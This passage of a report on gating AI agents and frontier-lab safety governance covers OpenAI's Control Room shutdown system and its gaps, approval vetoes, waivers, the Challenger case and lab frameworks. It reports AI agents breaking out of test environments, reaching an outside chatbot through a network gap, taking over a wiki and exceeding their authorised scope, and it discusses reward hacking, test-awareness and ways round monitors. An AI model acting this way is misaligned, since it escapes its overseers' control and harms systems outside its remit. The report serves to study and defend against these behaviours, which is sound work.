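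In November 2026 the company announced a permanent mechanism. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off their access to models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out how it works:

1. Every research job that involves agents must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough.
2. When a researcher starts a job, its code asks Control Room for a unique ID.
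3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and only then produces output.
5. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engine then denies its requests.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because many teams write research jobs and change them often. A shutdown feature inside each job would be only as reliable as that job's code. The engines have far fewer code paths, so OpenAI can enforce the same check across all of them.

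An order to stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the system caches recent authorisations to handle the volume of requests. An engine may therefore go on using an authorisation after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. In 35 seconds, a job running 1,200 agents, the number in the July incident, could get almost 12 agent-hours of model output.

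Control Room also fails closed, so the engines deny all requests if the service goes down. An outage therefore halts research instead of leaving it unsupervised, but it also gives researchers under pressure a reason to build an engine that skips the check. The technology news site CIOL reports that OpenAI runs continuous checks for such engines.

Cutting off a job's access to the model doesn't necessarily end the job. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running without further model output. A script an agent had already started could presumably keep running too, as the queued payments did in the manufacturer's Saturday drill.

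A fast stop also depends on somebody deciding to use it. In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically. Control Room could have cut off the run's access to the model within about 13 minutes of the request if the monitor had been able to trigger it as soon as it raised the alert, but it would have saved almost no time if people had still been unsure who was supposed to act.

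Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested these claims. CIOL points out that the company has published no independent results for the 35-second limit under different conditions, or any independent assessment of ways around the check. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, and it hasn't shown that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

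Outside assessors may eventually provide some of this evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, whose first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

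The manufacturer can use the same design on a small scale. Before releasing each payment, its payment system would check a central register to see whether the assistant's phase 4 approval is still valid. If the register didn't respond, the payment would be held for an employee. An outage would delay some small invoices, which the company can easily tolerate.

### Who signs

Control Room can check that an approval exists, but people still have to decide whether to give it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for its results. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run on a frontier model continues.

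Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, describes how a training run is approved. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate risk estimate. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone.

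Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a run than to start one. If three reviewers each have a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw and judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). If all three rely on the same misleading summary, that chance could be as low as 60%. The dissent report gives them a second account of the risk, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

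The senior research leader in charge of the run has an interest in finishing it, so they should not be able to approve it alone. Under OpenAI's guidelines, this leader may hold one of the vetoes, but a veto can only stop the run, not override an objection from the head of safety or the chief scientist.

The same leader answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and ITHome reports that this responsibility should count in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to take safety seriously but also to play down incidents, so the evidence should be out of the leader's control. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as accounts that nobody can overwrite.

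The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the requirement by calling for a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. OpenAI was still implementing the September guidelines when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that full implementation would be a large advance on current practice but might not be enough.

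A manufacturer can apply the same principle without a chief scientist. The head of accounts payable and the head of security could both sign the phase 4 record, and either could refuse. The project manager would present the evidence but not sign, because a delay counts against them. The chief executive may still be able to overrule both signers, but only through a waiver in their own name.

### A waiver that expires

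Some failures don't justify stopping a project. A criterion may turn out to be stricter than necessary, or the harm may be small and easy to reverse. If there is no official process for such cases, people will handle them informally.

Suppose the assistant meets every phase 4 criterion except the one on duplicate invoices. It paid six of the 100 test duplicates, and the limit is two. A software update that should fix the problem will arrive in three weeks, but the company is already losing early-payment discounts because it pays invoices late. The project manager asks for a waiver.

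| Part | The waiver |
|---|---|
| Unmet criterion | The assistant paid six of 100 duplicate invoices. The limit is two. |
| Reason | The fix arrives in three weeks, and waiting for it would cost the company discounts. |
| Compensating control | The payment system lowers the limit for each invoice from $500 to $150. Every morning, a clerk checks the previous day's payments for duplicates. |
| Approvers | The finance director and the head of security. Neither manages the project or answers for its launch date. |
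| Expiry | After 30 days. The payment credential expires at the same moment. |
| Renewal | Once, for 14 days at most. The chief executive has to approve it after seeing a new test. |
| If the criterion is still unmet | The assistant returns to phase 3, and employees approve every payment. |

The company chose $150 to keep losses within what the original criterion had already accepted. That criterion allowed two duplicates of $500 in every 100, which would cost at most $1,000. Six duplicates of $150 would cost at most $900. The lower limit also cuts the assistant's maximum daily payout from $10,000 to $3,000.

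The 6% rate is an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. At that rate, 100 duplicates would cost up to $1,950. The clerk's check helps limit losses if the rate is higher than estimated, because the company can ask for a refund while the payment is recent.

A compensating control should limit the harm from the specific failure. A promise to "monitor closely" or a new line in the assistant's prompt would not be enough. If the system meets the original threshold when retested with the control in place, the team no longer needs a waiver.

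Some criteria should never be waived. For the manufacturer, these include the block on payments to unverified accounts and the limits that the payment system enforces, because every calculation of the losses the assistant could cause depends on them.

When the assistant's credential expires with the waiver, the assistant loses its authority to pay invoices even if everyone has forgotten about the waiver. If the expiry date appears only in a spreadsheet, the assistant keeps paying them until somebody remembers to look.

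### The Challenger launch constraint

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's boosters against hot gas. Engineers found heat damage to the rings after several flights. In 1985, after one flight damaged both the main and the backup ring in a joint, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, a designation for safety problems serious enough to justify not launching.

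The shuttle kept flying despite the constraint. The Rogers Commission (1986), the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had imposed the constraint and then regularly waived it, six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. On 28 January 1986, a booster joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

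Six safe flights were very little evidence of safety. The formula used earlier for clean test results gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 39% on the disaster rate per flight. With all 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight included, the bound would still be about 12%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

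The commission also found that senior NASA officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. No rule required every level of management to consider them. Similarly, a company might let a project manager renew an agent's waiver month after month without telling the executives who would be responsible for the losses.

Opposition from engineers did not stop the launch either. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, who had no veto. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers did this to accommodate a major customer.

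The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that damage to the rings had gradually come to seem normal. If Vaughan is right, more paperwork for each waiver would not have been enough, because people can complete it in good faith every time. A limit on renewals doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger. After the manufacturer's single renewal, the payment credential expires, and the assistant can't get a new one until it passes the duplicate-invoice test.

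## How AI laboratories gate training, internal use and release

A failed gate does the manufacturer little harm, because employees can go on approving payments. An AI laboratory has more at stake, because it must decide whether to keep training a model before it knows what the finished model will be able to do, and its own staff then use that model on live systems before any customer does. OpenAI made several such decisions about its Astra models in the second half of 2026, and it published enough to show which criteria it used and, in most cases, when it had written them.

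### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Employees use the model for real work during internal deployment, and customers use it during external deployment. The safety review before each new stage covers the model and its safeguards.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, describes four layers of protection. The first is alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers intend. The second is isolation. The third is a set of classifiers that judge requests and actions and block the dangerous ones. The fourth is monitoring, with people ready to respond. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages.

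| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

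According to OpenAI, isolation matters most during research because nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI puts three barriers around a frontier model in training. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the training job from its host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

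OpenAI has several reasons for applying these controls to a model that no customer can use. The model has not finished its safety training or its review. Researchers may also run it on a larger scale than the public would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, a model also takes huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

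OpenAI calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products. The gate before this stage includes tests for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. OpenAI also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. It also tests monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

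For an agent that can reach source code and infrastructure, a staff-only pilot may be the largest single increase in authority, even though companies often treat it as the cautious first step.

Tests run before internal use can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of employees used it. The existing tests had not caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them. Limiting initial access reduced the impact of the failures the tests had missed.

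Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use as evidence for the release gate.

The weak point of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is that the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group, which may examine decisions at each stage. The leaders could therefore release a model against the group's advice, although a board committee oversees the decisions and could object.

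### High and Critical capability

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's capability-based policy for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three areas in which the company tracks capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds:

- **High** capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model.
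- **Critical** capability could create new routes to severe harm that have no precedent. OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The extra requirement at the Critical level makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do harm from inside the laboratory, before it reaches a release gate.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

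This definition is specific enough to guide a test, but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The standard for safeguards is even looser, because they have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The framework is therefore fairly clear about when a model needs stronger safeguards, but much less clear about when those safeguards are sufficient.

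The April 2025 version of the framework also lists research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. These include undermining safeguards, autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 were undermining safeguards, so the incident fell largely in a category for which the framework set no threshold.

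### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning fill part of that gap because they apply to every frontier run, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold. They cover reviews, vetoes and what the safety documents should contain.

Much of the advice is about preventing models from learning to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the model keeps the reward, training reinforces the cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends using agents and human reviewers to clean the training tasks, and adjusting the automated graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment.

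The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they could, they might penalise the model for writing that it planned to cheat, and it could learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Monitors that read its reasoning would then miss the cheating.

Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate above which it cannot move to the next phase. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass every behavioural criterion in this report. OpenAI recommends such a limit but does not appear to have published one.

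Two of the recommendations on operations resemble acceptance criteria. According to Bu, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model influenced, such as training data it generated or other models' work it graded. Otherwise, a laboratory could shut the model down and still pass its faults on to the next one. A tester could check the first recommendation by sending a false alert and leaving it unanswered, and the second by picking an old model and asking for a full list of its uses.

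OpenAI says the documents should ideally amount to safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". At a gate, a reviewer can reject a safety case for failing to argue that a run's safeguards are good enough, whereas a lab can meet a documentation requirement just by describing the safeguards, even if they are weak.

### The Astra decisions

OpenAI made the decisions below between July and October 2026. The table shows which criterion OpenAI applied to each decision and whether outsiders could have read that criterion beforehand.

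| Date | Decision | Criterion | Published beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No |
| 7 August | Pause any internal work on Astra that lacks stricter controls | The Critical cyber threshold and a new set of security controls | The threshold, yes. The controls, no. |
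| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | New safety and security requirements | In outline, ten days earlier |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical and approve a staged release | The Critical threshold, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Yes, but with no pass mark for the safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stop training and evaluating the most capable models | Models in training must not reach the internet | The isolation requirement, in outline. The conditions for restarting, no. |
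| Late September | Shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model stays within its authorised scope | The aim, yes. The pass mark, no. |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Under the framework, the duty to protect development begins when a model reaches that threshold, so OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had done so. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

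The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Work that did not meet them stopped. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed until the requirements were met. A phase gate should work this way, with the length of the delay depending on the criterion rather than a date. However, OpenAI wrote the controls after the problem appeared, and outsiders could not tell what it took to pass.

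**18 to 28 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the requirements in more detail. Any job that ran model-written code needed a stronger sandbox, and the network controls had to hold even if an attacker took over one job or one supporting service. The second requirement could become a good criterion, since a tester can take over one service and check whether they can reach the internet from it.

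OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it was using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that the run had restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

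On 1 September, *Path to Astra* also gave OpenAI's evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

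The evidence on safeguards was harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but about one in 12 still got through. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. They would still have to evade the classifiers and account monitoring, and OpenAI also applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky.

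Another test measured whether models given very hard or impossible hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The post does not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on Astra's true rate.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It may have been right, but it had published no threshold for Astra to meet, so an outsider could not have said whether a refusal rate of 85%, for example, would have been a failure.

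OpenAI released Astra in steps. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Other defenders would follow through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue, while ordinary customers got a more restricted version. OpenAI thus used the customer's identity as a further gate, much as the manufacturer gives its assistant one permission at a time.

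**20 September to 1 October.** A model in training then breached its isolation and reached an outside chatbot. One gap was enough to let this happen, although OpenAI had said publicly in August that no single compromise should be enough to open a route to the internet. During an 11-day pause in training, OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report on the new shutdown system, says that training resumed without internet access.

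OpenAI had restarted its largest run only 23 days before this breach, so the requirements it set in August were either incomplete or not fully tested. It published its guidelines on safety cases on 28 September, during the pause, so they could have informed the restart, but OpenAI was still putting them into practice.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to *Path to Astra* (1 September), staying within scope was a main aim of Astra's alignment training, but OpenAI had set no public threshold for it. Even without one, this is the clearest example of a laboratory's gate stopping a product, because the model was close to release and OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead.

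Across these decisions, OpenAI published its capability thresholds in advance but usually wrote or announced its standards for safeguards later. In August it acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way and that much of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. The November document on the three stages explains current practice but doesn't replace the framework's thresholds.

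### Anthropic's conditional pause

Most early safety policies included a promise to halt development and deployment if safeguards were too weak for the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, found conditions for doing so in the leading companies' policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known example, committed the company not to train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold without the safeguards required at that threshold.

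Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for better safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models.

Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would carry on and set the pace, while the careful company could no longer study the most capable models. This argument is serious because one laboratory's pause removes only the risk from its own models, and that benefit could be small if its rivals reach the same capability a few months later.

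But the change greatly weakens the policy as a gate. A usable criterion, as defined earlier in this report, must state the consequence of failure in advance. Under version 3.0, the consequence depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which no safety test can measure. Anthropic would also judge its own lead, and finding that it had none would let it continue the work. If every laboratory reasoned this way, none would stop unless it was clearly ahead.

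OpenAI halted important work twice in three months and kept its position among the leading laboratories, which is some evidence that a company can stop alone without falling behind. Both pauses lasted only days or weeks, though, so they are little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses a third arrangement. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may be approaching one. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of the three companies, quotes the rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

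An early warning gives the company time to prepare before the model becomes dangerous. But the rule requires a plan, not a particular result, and the council could approve a weak plan.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the framework to models that might manipulate people or resist human control. It also said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a relevant capability level. It planned to do the same before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research capabilities. OpenAI's guidelines on training, published a year later, place the review earlier, while the company is still training the model.

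### When a company writes its own test

Critics say that a company that writes, applies and revises its own criteria can always pass, because it can define a criterion loosely, leave it unpublished, or change it when a model is about to fail. METR noted that the companies' policies allow updates as understanding improves, and a company could use the same clause to relax a requirement.

Whether a laboratory discloses an incident can depend on how it defines one. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI knew but did not disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI did not say it would write criteria for reporting unauthorised activity short of a breach until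 Reuters revealed the case. In September it published a disclosure framework and six reports.

The people who apply the criteria also work for the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month before it had to decide whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

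Even an honest company could miss dangers that are not on its list. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that a list of worrying scenarios and warning signs will be incomplete in ways that could be fatal. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk an approach poses to society and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefit. This would in principle cover unlisted dangers, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate the total risk, and a company might have even more room to choose a convenient figure.

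OpenAI replies that criteria have to change because models change. It says its September guidelines reflect what it has learned so far, and it expects to revise them. It also argues that the Preparedness Framework has worked, because the company wrote it well before any model came near the thresholds and then followed it when models approached them in biology and cybersecurity.

The record supports part of this reply. OpenAI would hardly have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra if it could always pass its own requirements, and most of its changes to those requirements in August made them stricter. But those decisions depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, and the published rules would not have forced the same result if those people had been more willing to take a risk.

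Whether a change makes the criteria stricter or looser therefore matters more than the fact that a company made one. Microsoft does not allow its bug bar, described in the first section, to be relaxed once a project has begun. A laboratory could adopt the same rule by applying stricter criteria at once and looser criteria only to future models. OpenAI's August changes would have complied with this rule. Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge, but the pledge would have continued to cover models already in development.

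### Outside assessors

The four outside organisations that agreed in November to check some of OpenAI's claims are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI calls them embedded assessors. Mowshowitz quotes the terms that Apollo agreed to. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
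- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could disprove each of these claims; for example, a single clear attempt in the logs would refute the third. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns from an employee and cannot establish independently, but it can say so if OpenAI refuses.

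Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, considers the access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Assessors at Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial with an employee who is not on an approved list. This requirement could discourage the staff who most want to raise a problem.

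OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the list. The arrangement should make it harder for OpenAI to overstate its evidence, but OpenAI still decides whether a run goes ahead, and the assessors' main power is to publish.

### What academics doubt about AI safety cases

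*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies should have to write these arguments. A developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and a structured argument lets others see where the explanation is weak. The paper acknowledges that more research is needed before safety cases can properly inform such decisions. It doesn't cover companies that build products on somebody else's model, so the manufacturer would have to adapt the method.

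Older safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for a rethink of the method's foundations.

Safety cases are poorly suited to training runs. An engineer writing one for an aircraft can describe and test its parts, but a team writing one for a training run has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet and may have unexpected abilities. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge at each level.

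One response is to have each case cover only part of a training run. A team could write a case for the first 10%, test the model at that point and write a new case before continuing. If the tests found an ability that the first case had ruled out, the run would stop. This approach adds delay and assumes that dangerous abilities develop slowly enough for the tests to catch them.

Outsiders may also never see a laboratory's safety case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for anyone to verify their claims or decide who is liable when harm occurs. It proposes documentation and accountability rules that draw on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. A dissenting employee or an embedded assessor can test a private safety case to some extent, but a court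 or a victim who doesn't know about it could do little with it.

### What the law can enforce

Several laws now give companies' frameworks some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

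California law prohibits a company from ignoring its own criteria, but the company still chooses them and may relax a threshold if it explains why. A $1 million penalty is small next to the revenue from a frontier model, so the law's main effect is probably to make changes to the criteria visible.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. They will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

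The European Union comes closest to an enforceable gate. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale. Most large developers plan to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define in advance which risks it will accept, and proceed with a model only if it meets that standard. The company writes the standard itself, but EU officials can question whether it is adequate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

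OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. In a dispute, a regulator can hold OpenAI to the commitments in the legal document, but may find it harder to enforce a practice that appears only in a blog post or an internal guideline. Most of the requirements that OpenAI applied to Astra in August began as practices of this kind.

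OpenAI says the embedded assessor programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, which the company signed with other AI developers in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so no court could order OpenAI to continue the programme.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

A shared rule could make it easier for all companies to stop if each fears that its rivals will carry on. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards that would define good evidence and set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards.

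In November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary of a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past it. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model.

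OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests to tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. A laboratory can calculate it during training with little computation, and the result does not depend on what the model says about itself. OpenAI has published how its models' scores have changed over time.

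Perplexity would be a poor threshold by itself. Scores are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models split it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks, including attacks, with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text, so the model could become considerably more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

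The proposal also does not specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it. Laboratories would need to agree on both before any of them had a model near the limit, because after that each would know which limit suited it. They would also need someone other than the developer to run the test, and a penalty large enough that a company would rather stop than pay it.

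## Revising the threat model as the system grows

When the supplier-mail assistant passes its phase 4 gate, the manufacturer has evidence of how one model, with particular tools, data and permissions, handles the attacks its testers tried. If any of these changes, part of the evidence may no longer apply. A pass therefore has to expire, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Some changes are the company's own decisions, such as raising the payment limit. Others come from outside, such as a vendor updating a connector or a researcher publishing a new way to hide instructions in a PDF. New attacks can make a test result out of date even if the system hasn't changed, as happened with most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

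The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote, includes a hypothetical case similar to the manufacturer's. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries a trusted identity. The original check could have been sound for the system as first deployed.

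### Four questions about a change

A threat model is easier to revise if each threat has a named control and a named test. Part of the manufacturer's might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Independent boundary | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant put confidential prices in an image address. | The mail program does not load outside images. | 300 hostile emails |
| An email makes the assistant propose false bank details for a supplier. | An employee approves every edit. | 40 faulty items mixed into ordinary work |
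| An invoice directs money to a stranger's account. | The payment system pays only accounts that an employee has verified. | 300 attack attempts |
| A real supplier bills for goods that nobody ordered. | The payment system matches each invoice to a purchase order that an employee created. | 50 invoices without a valid order |
| The assistant connects to an outside server. | Network rules block every destination that is not on a list. | A script that tries 100 forbidden destinations |

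Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, offers four questions for this work, which a team can ask again whenever something changes:

- "What are we working on?" The team describes the change, usually with a simple diagram of where data flows.
- "What can go wrong?" It looks for mistakes and attacks that the change makes possible.
- "What are we going to do about it?" It can add a control, drop the feature, accept the risk or pass it to someone else, such as an insurer.
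- "Did we do a good job?" At a phase gate, test results should supply most of the answer.

Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" implies that the team has to analyse the whole system each time, including finished parts that are hard to change. Reviews then keep reopening old decisions. *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), a survey that the security-software company Security Compass commissioned, puts the average time for a full threat model at about 12 days. That figure is rough because it comes from broad answers such as "hours" and "weeks", but few teams could spend nearly that long on every connector update.

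A review limited to the changed part can miss harm that arises when that part interacts with an unchanged one. Shostack acknowledges such "compositional threats" but warns that as analysts take in ever larger views of a system, less of what they find is something the team can act on. A workable compromise is to start from the change and follow every path that runs through it, even into parts of the system that nobody has touched. OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted content to a consequential effect and then identifying the independent boundary that limits the effect. For a change to an existing agent, the steps are:

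1. List the inputs, actions, data and users that the change adds.
2. Follow each new input forward to every serious effect it could cause. Follow each new action back to every untrusted input that could trigger it.
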